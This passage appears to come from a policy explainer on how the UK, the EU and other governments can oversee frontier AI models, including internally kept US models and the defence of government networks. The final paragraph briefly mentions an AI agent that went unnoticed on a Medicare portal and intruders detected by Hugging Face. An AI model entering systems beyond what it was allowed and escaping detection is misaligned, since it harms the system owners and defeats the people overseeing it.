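| Talks between states | what the other government knows and will share | depends on what each side can offer | none directly |

Britain's AI Security Institute knows a great deal about the models but cannot make anyone act on what it knows. The European Commission can order a model off the EU market, but it needs equally good testers to know when it should. A formal arrangement between the two would help both, if the companies and the US government let the institute share its results.

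None of these governments can do much about a dangerous model that an American company keeps for its own use. The model is not on sale, so they cannot order the company to withdraw it, and testers cannot buy access to it. Only the American government could inspect the laboratory or stop the work, so the lack of a federal law is a problem for Australia and France as well as for the United States.

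Foreign governments can still protect their own networks. The staff who ran the Medicare portal missed OpenAI's agent, but Hugging Face, a company with far fewer resources than a national government, detected its intruders itself. A health ministry can monitor its own logs as closely without permission from AI companies in California.
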